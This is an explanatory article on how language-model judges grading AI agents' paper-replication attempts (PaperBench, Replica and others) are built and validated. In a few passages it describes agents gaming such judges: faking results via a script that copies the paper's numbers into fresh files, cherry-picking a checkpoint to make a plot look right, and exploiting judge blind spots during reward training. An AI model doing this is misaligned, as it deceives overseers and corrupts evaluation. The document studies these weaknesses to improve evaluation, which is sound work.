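# Validating language-model judges that grade attempts to replicate machine-learning papers

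## How attempts to replicate a paper are graded

Replicating a machine-learning paper means reproducing its reported results with newly written code. This requires working out the method from the text, programming it, running the experiments and comparing the results with those in the paper. AI developers use this task to test AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, browse the web and work for hours without a person directing each step. The agents produce far more work than experts have time to grade, so another language model grades it. That model, together with its prompts and tools, is called a judge.

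### The task

The standard example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all from the small group that the conference selected for talks or special notice. It excludes papers whose experiments needed several linked machines, closed commercial models or new human participants, so a single computer should suffice for each replication.

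An agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the original authors clear up ambiguities. It may search the internet, but it may not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Its submission, also called a replication attempt, is a code repository with a script, reproduce.sh, that runs everything from start to finish. The graders copy the repository to a fresh machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. A result counts only if this run produces it, which stops an agent from typing the paper's numbers into a results file. In OpenAI's experiments, agents had up to 12 hours to work, and their scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most attempts tried to compute very little.

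### The rubric

Each paper has its own rubric, a tree of requirements that the agent does not see. The root is the broadest requirement, that the submission reproduce the paper's core contributions. Each level below splits the requirements above it into narrower ones, down to the leaves, which a submission either passes or fails. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, over several weeks, and kept splitting requirements until they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check any leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric.

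Leaves come in three types. The instructions to agents explain them with an imaginary paper whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's. A submission with a correct counting script passes on Code Development. If reproduce.sh runs the script, the submission passes on Execution. If the resulting file shows a count of three, it passes on Result Match. The real leaves in the table below concern a paper about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update.

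| Leaf type | Number of leaves | What the judge looks at | A real example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | Source code and reproduce.sh | Code exists to generate a named model's predictions on the P3 test set, score them by exact match and build two datasets from them |
| Execution | 4,076 | Source code, reproduce.sh and the log of the run | The evaluation of one forecasting method has run on every model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in the paper's first table, and has recorded F1 scores |
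| Result Match | 566 | reproduce.sh, the log and the files that the run produced | The recorded scores show that removing one term from the method lowers average F1 in all setups |

In principle, Result Match leaves would be enough on their own, since replication means matching the results. But nearly every attempt would then score zero, so the other two types give partial credit. Grading only Code Development leaves would be enough if a reader could be certain that code was correct without running it, but that is rarely possible. OpenAI offers a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and grades only the code. The scores of OpenAI's o1 model on this variant correlated at only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark.

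### From leaf verdicts to a replication score

Each node in the tree has a weight based on its importance relative to its siblings. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf scores 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the replication score. For example, an invented rubric might have two branches, the method (weight 2) and the main experiment (weight 3), with three leaves on each.

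| Branch | Leaf requirement | Weight in branch | Verdict | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Correct code for the model | 2 | pass | 20% |
| Method | Correct code for the training loss | 1 | pass | 10% |
| Method | Correct code for the baseline | 1 | fail | 10% |
| Experiment | Correct code for the evaluation | 1 | pass | 15% |
| Experiment | The evaluation has run on all datasets | 1 | fail | 15% |
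| Experiment | The method beats the baseline | 2 | fail | 30% |

The method branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, and the experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25. The root score is then (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.45, which gives a replication score of 45%, although the submission passed half of its leaves. A wrong verdict would move the score by 30 percentage points on the last leaf and by 10 on the baseline.

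An agent's overall score is the simple average of its replication scores on the 20 papers. Each paper counts equally regardless of how many leaves its rubric has, so a typical leaf in the smallest rubric counts about 28 times as much as a typical leaf in the largest.

An average rubric has 416 leaves, and in early trials Starace and colleagues found that experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. For a cost comparison, they assumed only 12 hours per attempt. At that rate, grading the 646 runs behind their published results would have taken 7,752 hours, or roughly four years of one expert's working time. They instead used a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini model, whose grades had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with experts' grades on a small set of attempts.

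### Measuring agreement with an expert

The meaning of an F1 score of 0.83 depends on how F1 is calculated. Suppose an expert grades 100 leaves and finds that the submission meets 20 of them. These grades are the human reference labels, which the test treats as correct. A judge then grades the same 100 leaves.

| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 15 | 10 | 25 |
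| Judge: fail | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column gives their values for a judge that marks every leaf as failed without evaluating any of them.

| Measure | Meaning | This judge | Fails everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the expert's | 85/100 = 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that the expert also passed | 15/25 = 0.60 | undefined |
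| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of met requirements that the judge passes | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Specificity | Share of unmet requirements that the judge fails | 70/80 = 0.875 | 1 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 30/45 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.57 | 0 |

The judge passes 25% of leaves and the expert passes 20%. If both graded at random at those rates, they would both pass a leaf 5% of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both fail it 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80), so they would agree 65% of the time by chance. Kappa is their actual agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Their actual agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

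The idle judge is only five points less accurate than the working one. Its accuracy would be even higher on real submissions, because agents in 2025 met so few of the harder requirements. As graded by the o3-mini judge, the best agent in OpenAI's main experiment met 35.4% of Code Development requirements by weight, but only 1.8% of Execution and 0.7% of Result Match requirements. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government software collection, includes an idle judge as a placeholder for trying out the software.

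If a submission meets 2 leaves in 100, a judge that fails every leaf has an accuracy of 0.98. The working judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, would average 0.87 and look worse. Its F1 score would fall from 0.67 to 0.19 and its kappa from 0.57 to 0.16, even though it would still distinguish met requirements from unmet ones equally well. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.81.

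*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy, mainly because of this stability. The paper also criticizes F1 for ignoring the requirements that a judge correctly marks as unmet. This flaw will matter more as agents improve. If a submission meets 80 of 100 requirements, a judge that passes everything has an F1 score of 0.89 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. In 75% of 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models. For F1, the figure was 62%. The simulation assumed that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model's work, which may not be true of real judges.

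Collot and colleagues argue against kappa, saying that it is inappropriate to correct for chance when the right answer is known and that kappa can fall toward zero when one verdict is rare. The figures above show that the second objection is sound. The first is weaker in this field, where the "right answer" is usually one expert's reading of somebody else's code.

Kappa remains common. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on agents' use of software tools, follows a convention in which a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 is fair, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate and 0.6 or higher is substantial. Two of its judges gave the same verdict 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. The gap between raw agreement and kappa also varies by benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of judges on chat answers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51 on one benchmark,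 and 0.96 and 0.90 on another. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, even for the same judge.

### Valid for which purpose

No single value of any of these measures makes a judge valid. The professional standards in educational testing define validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) concludes that research must therefore examine whether a test is adequate for specific purposes. People use a replication judge's scores in at least three ways: to measure how much of a paper one submission reproduced, to rank agents, and to reward an agent during training.

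A claim about one submission requires an accurate score, which agreement on leaves does not guarantee. In the earlier example, where the submission meets 20 of 100 leaves, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.675 would pass 45 leaves, while a judge with the two figures reversed would pass 17 or 18. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Errors can also cancel. In the small tree above, a judge that wrongly failed the training loss and wrongly passed the baseline would get two of six verdicts wrong and still report 45%. *Dear Algo* (2026), which is about judges of search and recommendation results, makes the general point that neither agreement nor a good correlation across systems calibrates a numeric score. Validating the score requires the signed difference between the judge's score and an expert's for each submission, not just a match on average. A study of physics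 marking, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), found that where marking rests on holistic judgement, a judge can reproduce the spread of human marks without distinguishing strong work from weak.

A judge can score agents inaccurately and still rank them correctly. If it adds ten points to every agent's score, the order stays the same, which is why Inspect Evals tells users to keep one judge model when they compare agents. Errors that differ between agents can change the order. In a study outside paper replication, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-mark 4,000 pairs of chat answers on which users had already voted. Every judge agreed poorly with the individual votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. Yet the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered the nine chat systems almost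 as the voters did, reversing two of the 36 possible pairs. Claude Opus 5.5, with a kappa of 0.20, reversed six, and GPT-6 Luna, at 0.05, reversed fifteen. Agreement on individual votes must be lower partly because one user's preference is a noisy label, and the noise averages out over many votes. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports a similar result for search, where some crude labelling rules agreed poorly with human labels but ranked search systems well. It concludes that a source of labels needs testing both on its agreement with human labels and on the rankings it produces.

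Training places different demands on a judge, because its scores are fed back to an agent as rewards and the agent learns to produce whatever the judge passes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model, a scorer used in this way, can order every pair of outputs correctly and still train a language model less well than a less accurate scorer does. Accuracy in this sense covers only the order of the outputs, while training also depends on how far apart their rewards are. For picking the best of several finished outputs, a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal. The experiments in *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that accuracy on a benchmark was necessary but not sufficient for good training results. In addition, an agent can learn to exploit a judge's blind spots during training, because any submission that wrongly passes earns a reward. Error rates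 from ordinary submissions cannot show how well a judge would withstand this, and Starace and colleagues left tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

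## How the automated judges work

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, follows a fixed procedure. It gathers files from a submission, puts them into one long prompt with the paper and a single leaf requirement, and takes an ordinary language model's answer as the verdict. The model cannot open other files or run anything. Some newer judges are agents that can do both.

### How SimpleJudge selects files

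SimpleJudge, designed by Starace and colleagues, grades each leaf independently, so it runs its grading procedure 416 times for an average rubric. It first filters files by leaf type. For Code Development and Execution leaves, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and skips folders unrelated to the source code, such as those holding installed Python packages. For Result Match leaves, it keeps documentation and plain-text files that are likely to contain tables, such as CSV and JSON files. These result files must also have been last modified after reproduce.sh started.

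The time check enforces the rule that only results from the graders' own run count. But a timestamp shows only when a program last wrote to a file. If reproduce.sh runs a program that copies the paper's numbers from its own source code into a new CSV file, that file passes the filter. The judge does not see source code when it grades Result Match leaves, so the leaf would pass. The judge does see the code when it grades an Execution leaf for the same experiment, and could catch the trick there. The filter can also lead the judge to fail a genuine result. If a script saves a result only as an image of a graph, no file on the list contains it, and the judge has to find the numbers in the log.

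The remaining files may still be too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If they fit with 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to spare, SimpleJudge includes all of them. If not, the model ranks them by relevance to the leaf, and SimpleJudge adds the top ten in order, as long as there is room. To rank them, the model receives the paper, the requirement and a list of file names and folders, but not the files' contents. It could therefore overlook a training loss that the agent put in a file called utils.py. If a requirement depends on more than these ten files, SimpleJudge must also leave out some of the relevant code.

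The main prompt makes these omissions worse by telling the judge that it has all the submission's files and should treat anything missing as a failure. If SimpleJudge has cut files, the judge doesn't have them all, and it can fail a requirement that the agent met because the decisive file ranked eleventh and was left out. This error makes the judge harsher, and it should affect large submissions most, because small ones fit in the context window whole.

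### From prompt to verdict

The main prompt contains the paper's text and addendum. Some papers have a second addendum, for the judge only, with reference information for grading. The selected files come next, then reproduce.sh and, for Execution and Result Match leaves, the log of the run.

Starace and colleagues give two accounts of what else the judge sees. In the main text of their paper, the prompt includes the full rubric, and SimpleJudge always cuts the submission to ten files. In Appendix D, the prompt includes only the leaf's direct ancestors and preceding siblings, and SimpleJudge cuts the submission only if the files do not fit. The prompt printed with the paper matches the appendix on how much of the rubric to include, so the appendix is probably the better guide for anyone rebuilding the judge. The full rubric could show the model which later results a piece of code has to support,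 but the largest rubric has 2,551 nodes, which would take up space that the files need.

In both accounts, the judge receives other requirements but not the verdicts on them. It may therefore fail the code for a training method and then pass a result that depends on that code, and no later step resolves the inconsistency.

For every leaf type, the judge also sees the submission's README files. The task instructions require agents to write one that describes what they achieved and how the code relates to the paper. This helps the judge navigate the submission, but it also presents the agent's own account of its success alongside the evidence. The printed prompt does not warn the judge against trusting that account. A README that reports a completed experiment could lead the judge to pass a doubtful leaf.

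The judge must answer in three parts. It first describes what a correct solution should look like, based on the paper. It then compares the files with that description, naming the ones it relies on, and finally gives a score of 0 or 1 with reasons. The order is presumably meant to make the judge set a standard before it evaluates the files, although they are already in the prompt when it begins. The prompt also tells the judge to be strict and always give a score. The judge may express uncertainty in its reasoning, but this doesn't change how much the score counts.

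The judge may also give credit for broken code on Code Development leaves, because it grades them without running the code or seeing the log. For example, a program whose neural network has two layers of incompatible sizes may look like a faithful version of the method but crash on its first step. The judge would see the crash in the log only when grading the other two leaf types, so the same submission can earn credit for a correct implementation and lose credit for failing to run.

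In the last step, a second model, GPT-4o, reads the judge's answer and extracts the score, a short explanation and a note of whether the score is valid. This can go wrong even when the judge reasoned correctly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for judges of other kinds of agent work. An agent had to find and rename a file. The judge confirmed that no file with the new name existed and concluded that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The researchers suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before giving a final verdict, or that the software picked up an earlier part of its output.

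### Judges that can investigate

An agentic judge decides what to look at as it goes along. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, express the difference in symbols. A fixed-context judge computes a verdict ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work and C is the material supplied with it. An agentic judge instead builds up a record of its findings, s, in steps:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

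At step t, the judge's policy π chooses an action a_t, such as opening a file. The action returns an observation o_t, in this case the file's contents, and the function u adds it to a record. After the last step, T, the function g turns the record into a verdict.

SimpleJudge is close to being agentic, since its ranking step selects evidence, but it selects only once, before reading any file. If an agentic judge opens the main script and finds that the training loss comes from utils.py, it can open utils.py next. According to You and colleagues, when a judge is built as a chain of stages, a mistake at an early stage constrains every later judgement. This applies to SimpleJudge's file ranking.

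The judge for Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks published in August 2026, can investigate in this way. Falck, Sabri and colleagues built Replica to train an agent called Faraday (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). In each task, an agent has an hour to reproduce one figure from a paper, using one-seventh of a graphics processor and a copy of the paper without that figure. Many of the original experiments are far too large to run within these limits. The agent may then run a smaller version, and the judge has to decide whether it is still faithful to the paper.

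Grading takes two models. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric for the task, following general instructions. It does not see the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim instead of details such as axis ranges. The judge itself is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It receives the agent's workspace, including the code, its version history and the final plot, along with the full transcript of the agent's work and the original figure. It has ten minutes to explore these with the same tools and computing power that the agent had, and it may rerun the code. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions:

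- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the attempt supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat.

The overall score is the average of the five. In the later stages of training, the judge graded each attempt three times, and Faraday learned from the mean. The judge also divided the credit among the steps in the transcript.

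A transcript can reveal things that are not visible in a finished repository. When Falck and colleagues inspected attempts that had scored well below Faraday's, they found one whose plot alone would have looked like a success. The agent had used a network's starting values to steer it toward the desired behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show the right result.

The procedure can introduce errors of its own. The transcript contains far more of the agent's commentary than a README does, so a judge that trusts such commentary has more chances to be misled. In ten minutes, a judge can rerun only part of an hour of experiments. The model that writes the rubric cannot see the figure, so it has to guess what the figure shows. One published rubric calls for separate curves for two network designs, partly because other figures in the same paper have them, and describes a logarithmic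 axis as plausible. A wrong guess could lower the score of a good attempt, unless the judge notices that the rubric conflicts with the original figure.

### Hundreds of verdicts or five scores

| | SimpleJudge | Replica's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Work graded | Replication of a whole paper | Replication of one figure |
| Source of the rubric | Researchers and an author of the paper | Claude Opus 4.7 |
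| Sees the agent's transcript | No | Yes |
| Can run code | No | Yes, within ten minutes |
| Form of the verdict | 0 or 1 for each leaf | 0 to 1 on five dimensions |
| Overall score | Weighted average up the tree | Simple average |

In PaperBench, partial credit comes only from the mix of passed and failed leaves, whereas in Replica the judge decides how much to give, within limits set by rubrics that describe what earns 0, 0.5 or 1. One task compares a recurrent neural network with and without extra connections to its three gates, which control its memory. For implementation, an agent gets 0 if it trains only one version and 0.5 if it builds both but leaves out the extra connections to one gate. It gets 1 if it builds both correctly and tests them at several settings, even with fewer repetitions than in the paper. Two judges who agree on the facts could still give different scores to an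 attempt that falls between these descriptions.

A judge's mistake also affects the score differently in the two forms. The average leaf in an average PaperBench rubric is worth about a quarter of a percentage point, so one wrong verdict usually changes the score very little, although an error on a heavily weighted leaf can change it a lot. Each of Replica's dimensions is worth 20 percentage points, so an attempt that gave no support to the paper's claim could still score 80% if it earned full marks on everything else.

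Binary verdicts are easier to check than fractional scores because an expert can grade the same leaf, and each disagreement is either a wrong pass or a wrong failure on a known requirement. A score of 0.6 on implementation is harder to check. Falck and colleagues instead compared their judge's ranking of attempts with human experts' rankings.

Starace and colleagues also tried merging everything below a certain depth of the rubric tree into one large requirement, which SimpleJudge scored from 0 to 1. On one submission, merging below the third level gave nearly the same replication score as grading every leaf, at a tenth of the cost. They call the result preliminary and report that the method did not work well enough in other cases. A merged requirement is harder to grade because the judge must keep track of many conditions at once. Starace and colleagues expect rubrics to need less detail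 as judges become more reliable.

### Whether tools improve judging

Falck and colleagues compared their judge with a second one that used a single general prompt for all tasks. Both judges were the same coding agent with the same tools, so the comparison shows the effect of the rubrics. AJ-Bench, from April 2026, isolates the effect of tools, but it contains no paper-replication tasks, so its results are useful here only as a comparison.

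Shi and colleagues collected 516 records of agents attempting 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. Human annotators, or scripts whose output people reviewed, labeled most of the attempts as successes or failures. A majority vote of six language models provided the labels for 27 of the web research records. Some judges read only the record, while others also had tools to browse the web or, for the other tasks, inspect a working copy of the files, database or document as the agent had left it.

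Two models from 2025 served as judges both with and without tools. With tools, the average F1 score over seven groups of tasks rose from 0.590 to 0.724 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.645 to 0.773 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The choice of model mattered about as much. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.751 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

These averages weight each group equally, although the three office groups, where GPT-5 mini made its largest gains, contain only a fifth of the records. Weighting each group by its number of records lowers GPT-5 mini's average gain from 0.134 to 0.095 and raises DeepSeek's from 0.129 to 0.137.

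The file management group most resembles grading a replication attempt, because the judge has to check what is actually on a disk. The table shows this group and the larger of the two web research groups. The balanced accuracy in the last column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Task group | Judge | Tools | F1 score | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed | Balanced accuracy |
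|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | GPT-5 mini | No | 0.60 | 42% | 34% | 0.62 |
| Files | GPT-5 mini | Yes | 0.68 | 38% | 25% | 0.68 |
| Files | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 0.60 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Files | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 0.73 | 49% | 9% | 0.71 |
| Web research | GPT-5 mini | No | 0.68 | 39% | 38% | 0.62 |
| Web research | GPT-5 mini | Yes | 0.76 | 37% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Web research | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 0.63 | 21% | 49% | 0.65 |
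| Web research | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 0.82 | 36% | 17% | 0.73 |

Tools helped in every pair, mostly because the judges wrongly failed fewer successful attempts. On the file tasks, DeepSeek with tools recognised nearly all the successful attempts but still passed half of the unsuccessful ones. In web research, it passed more unsuccessful attempts with tools than without. Its F1 score there rose by 0.19, but its balanced accuracy rose by only 0.08.

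F1 also makes the judges without tools look better than they are. The error rates imply that 58 of the 129 attempts at file tasks succeeded, so a judge that passed every attempt would have an F1 score of 0.62. Both models scored slightly lower than that without tools.

On the file tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with tools, with an F1 score of 0.63 instead of 0.70. GPT-5 mini fell from 0.61 to 0.51 on the smaller web research group when Shi and colleagues ran it in ReAct, a framework that makes a model write out its reasoning before each action. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini with tools averaged 0.724 at low reasoning effort, 0.760 at medium and 0.738 at high. Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of interaction raised its scores, with the largest gains when the limit had been very low.

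Most of the remaining errors came from misinterpreting evidence. When DeepSeek with tools misjudged a file task, it had misread a tool's output in about 56% of cases and drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 37%. It had skipped a necessary tool or used the wrong one in only about 7%.

One of these cases closely resembles the grading of machine-learning code. An agent had to repair VoteNet, a neural network for detecting objects in 3D scans, in which one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole of the right file and followed the data through several layers, but it concentrated on the agent's change and never checked the size of the faulty layer. Being able to open files would have solved SimpleJudge's problem of missing files, but this judge could open them and still missed the bug. Running the code might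 have revealed it if the judge had tested that layer.

In their survey, You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found more mixed gains. They used published scores and ran the judges themselves where scores were missing. The benchmarks mainly test whether a judge prefers the same answers as people do. A judge can often decide this from the text alone, so tools are less useful than when the evidence is in a log or a results file. You and colleagues therefore call for separate tests of how reliably agentic judges find and use evidence.

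## JudgeEval: testing a judge against expert grades, item by item

PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, scored an F1 of 0.83 on a separate test called JudgeEval. Starace and colleagues graded a small set of replication attempts by hand, had SimpleJudge grade the same attempts, and compared the grades on each leaf of the rubric. This test, from early 2025, is the most direct evidence on whether a language model can grade machine-learning replications as an expert would.

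### How the test set was made

JudgeEval covers five papers. Four belong to PaperBench's 20, and the fifth comes from a small development set that OpenAI drew from NeurIPS 2024 workshops. For each paper, the researchers prepared partial replications, either by writing code from scratch or by altering the original authors' published code. They then graded every leaf of the rubric themselves. They used partial replications because these test a judge on both met and unmet requirements.

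Attempts that start from the original authors' code are still far from perfect. Starace and colleagues found that these codebases were often incomplete or buggy, and none included the reproduce.sh script that PaperBench requires. A submission without that script scores zero on all Execution and Result Match leaves, so someone must have added the script to every attempt that met any of those leaves.

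The researchers report neither the number of attempts nor the number of leaves. They name one attempt, rice/0, which is for RICE, a paper on training reinforcement-learning agents. The RICE rubric has 361 leaves. Based on the sizes of the other rubrics, one attempt for each of the four PaperBench papers would give between 618 and 4,161 leaves in total, of which only 40 to 202 would be Result Match leaves.

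### Scores of the five judges

Starace and colleagues ran SimpleJudge with five OpenAI models. Newer models have since overtaken all five. The last three columns give the F1 score by leaf type.

| Judge model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
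| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

(For o1-mini, the paper's appendix gives an overall F1 of 0.77 instead of 0.78.)

OpenAI chose o3-mini because it scored within a point of o1 at less than a tenth of the price. With an accuracy of 0.83, the judge disagreed with the human grader on about one leaf in six.

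o3-mini's agreement with the expert grades varied by type of leaf. On a scale where the random judge scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, o3-mini scored 89% on Result Match leaves, 65% on Execution and 49% on Code Development. This order is to be expected from the tasks. For a Result Match leaf, the judge usually checks whether the numbers in a file agree with those in the paper, and if the file doesn't exist, the attempt fails that leaf. For a Code Development leaf, the judge has only the code to go on.

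Stronger models helped least on Code Development leaves. F1 rose by only 0.13 on these leaves from GPT-4o-mini to o3-mini, compared with 0.28 on Execution leaves, where the smaller model had done little better than chance. o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored slightly below GPT-4o on Code Development, although it was clearly better overall. Starace and colleagues consider an F1 of 0.72 on this leaf type acceptable for tracking progress. A judge's weakness on Code Development matters because the agents of the time earned nearly all their credit from those leaves.

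### The averaging and the random baseline

All these figures are macro-averages. Starace and colleagues calculated each measure for each of the five papers and took the simple average, so a paper with 100 leaves counts as much as one with 1,000.

Macro-averaging often also means calculating one F1 score with "met" as the target verdict and another with "unmet" as the target, then averaging the two. It is unclear from their description whether they did this as well. An ordinary F1 score treats only "met" as the target. The example judge from earlier, with 15 correct passes, 70 correct failures and 15 errors, has an F1 of 0.67 on passes and 0.90 on failures, so its ordinary F1 would be 0.67 and its averaged F1 would be 0.79.

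Two oddities in the results suggest that the researchers may have averaged the scores over both verdicts, pass and fail. First, GPT-4o-mini's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, although the harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them. Second, the random judge scores higher on all leaves together than on any single type. For one attempt, an F1 that counts only passes must fall between the lowest and highest scores for the three types. An F1 averaged over both verdicts can exceed all three, for example when most of the code requirements are met and most of the execution requirements are not. But averaging over five very different papers could also produce both patterns, so they don't settle the question. If the figures do cover both verdicts, the main objection to F1, that it ignores correctly identified failures, doesn't apply to them.

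The random judge marks leaves as met or unmet by chance, so its accuracy is close to 0.5 on any material. Its F1 score, however, depends on the share of leaves that the human grader passed, which Starace and colleagues do not report. The table gives the average F1 score from random judging for different shares.

| Share of leaves met | F1 counting passes only | F1 averaged over both verdicts |
|---|---|---|
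| 2% | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.45 |

If F1 counts only passes, the published baseline of 0.49 is consistent with attempts that met about half of their requirements. If F1 covers both passes and failures, the share could equally be about a third or two thirds. The baseline for Result Match leaves alone is 0.46, which is inconsistent under either convention with attempts that hardly ever matched a result.

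If about half of the leaves in each paper were met, the judge and the expert would agree by chance about half the time, whatever the judge's pass rate, and kappa would be about twice the accuracy minus one. That gives kappas of 0.66 for o3-mini, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, usually called substantial, moderate and fair agreement. These conversions are rough, but they make JudgeEval easier to compare with studies that report only kappa.

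### Real submissions met far fewer requirements

Agents in 2025 met far fewer than half of the requirements. The table shows the weighted share of requirements that the o3-mini judge passed in three sets of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent in the main experiment, but o1 did better than it when OpenAI stopped agents from ending their work early. The human participants were researchers who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in machine learning, and their figures are for the best of three attempts on each of three papers.

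| Who made the attempt | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, made to use all its time | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

JudgeEval's error rates therefore do not carry over to the benchmark. On JudgeEval, o3-mini got 17 leaves in 100 wrong. Its precision and recall were equal, which suggests that wrong passes and wrong failures were about equally common, so it wrongly passed perhaps eight or nine leaves in 100. It cannot have wrongly passed that many of Claude's Execution requirements, because it passed only 1.8% of them in total. Most of the failures were presumably easy to see, since an experiment that a script never ran leaves no trace in the log.

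This is partly reassuring, since it means the judge gave very little undeserved credit for running experiments or matching results. But it leaves almost untested whether the judge misses real successes. If Claude had really matched 1.4% of results and the judge had credited only half of them, the judge's accuracy would hardly have changed. JudgeEval's score of 0.94 on this leaf type comes from attempts in which matched results were much more common, and a judge may be more likely to miss a rare success in a messy submission than a result produced by code the researchers had prepared themselves.

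Later agents complete more of the work, so their submissions should look more like JudgeEval's in this one respect.

### Five papers are a small sample

Leaves from the same attempt are not independent, so a test with hundreds or thousands of leaves is less informative than its size suggests. The largest PaperBench rubric has 1,815 Execution leaves. If a submission's script crashed in its first second, all of them would fail together, and a judge that noticed the crash would get 1,815 verdicts right from one observation. A judge that misread how an attempt was organised could get hundreds wrong at once. The effective sample size for estimating how well the judge would do on a new paper is closer to five than to a thousand.

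Starace and colleagues give no results for individual papers and no margin of error on the averages. If, to take an invented figure, the judge's F1 score varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 0.10, a 95% confidence interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.71 to 0.95. Comparisons between judges are more reliable, because all of them graded the same attempts and a difficult paper lowers all their scores. The gap of 0.24 between GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.01 between o3-mini and o1 is too small to mean anything. Starace and colleagues say that o1's lead on Code Development and Execution may be noise. The same caution should apply to o3-mini's lead on Result Match, by far the rarest leaf type. RICE has only 13 such leaves, so with one attempt per paper, a single changed verdict there would move the judge's average accuracy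 on that type by 1.5 percentage points.

Starace and colleagues offer the test set for both developing and assessing judges, which also creates a risk. Anyone who adjusts a prompt until it scores well on the five papers, and then reports that score, will overstate how well the judge does on other papers. OpenAI's choice of o3-mini from five candidates is a mild case of this, but the effect is too small to explain much of o3-mini's lead over random verdicts.

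JudgeEval's measures also leave out the rubric's weights, so poor grading on the few leaves that decide a replication score would barely lower a judge's results. The paper compares the judge's overall score with the human grader's for only one attempt, rice/0, in the experiment on merging requirements.

### A stand-in for a human judge?

Starace and colleagues conclude from the F1 score of 0.83 that their judge is "a reasonable stand-in for a human judge". An obvious test is whether the judge disagrees with an expert more than a second expert would. That requires two experts to grade the same attempts independently, and the paper doesn't report any measure of agreement between human graders. Its chart of performance against cost shows an assumed perfect score for the expert.

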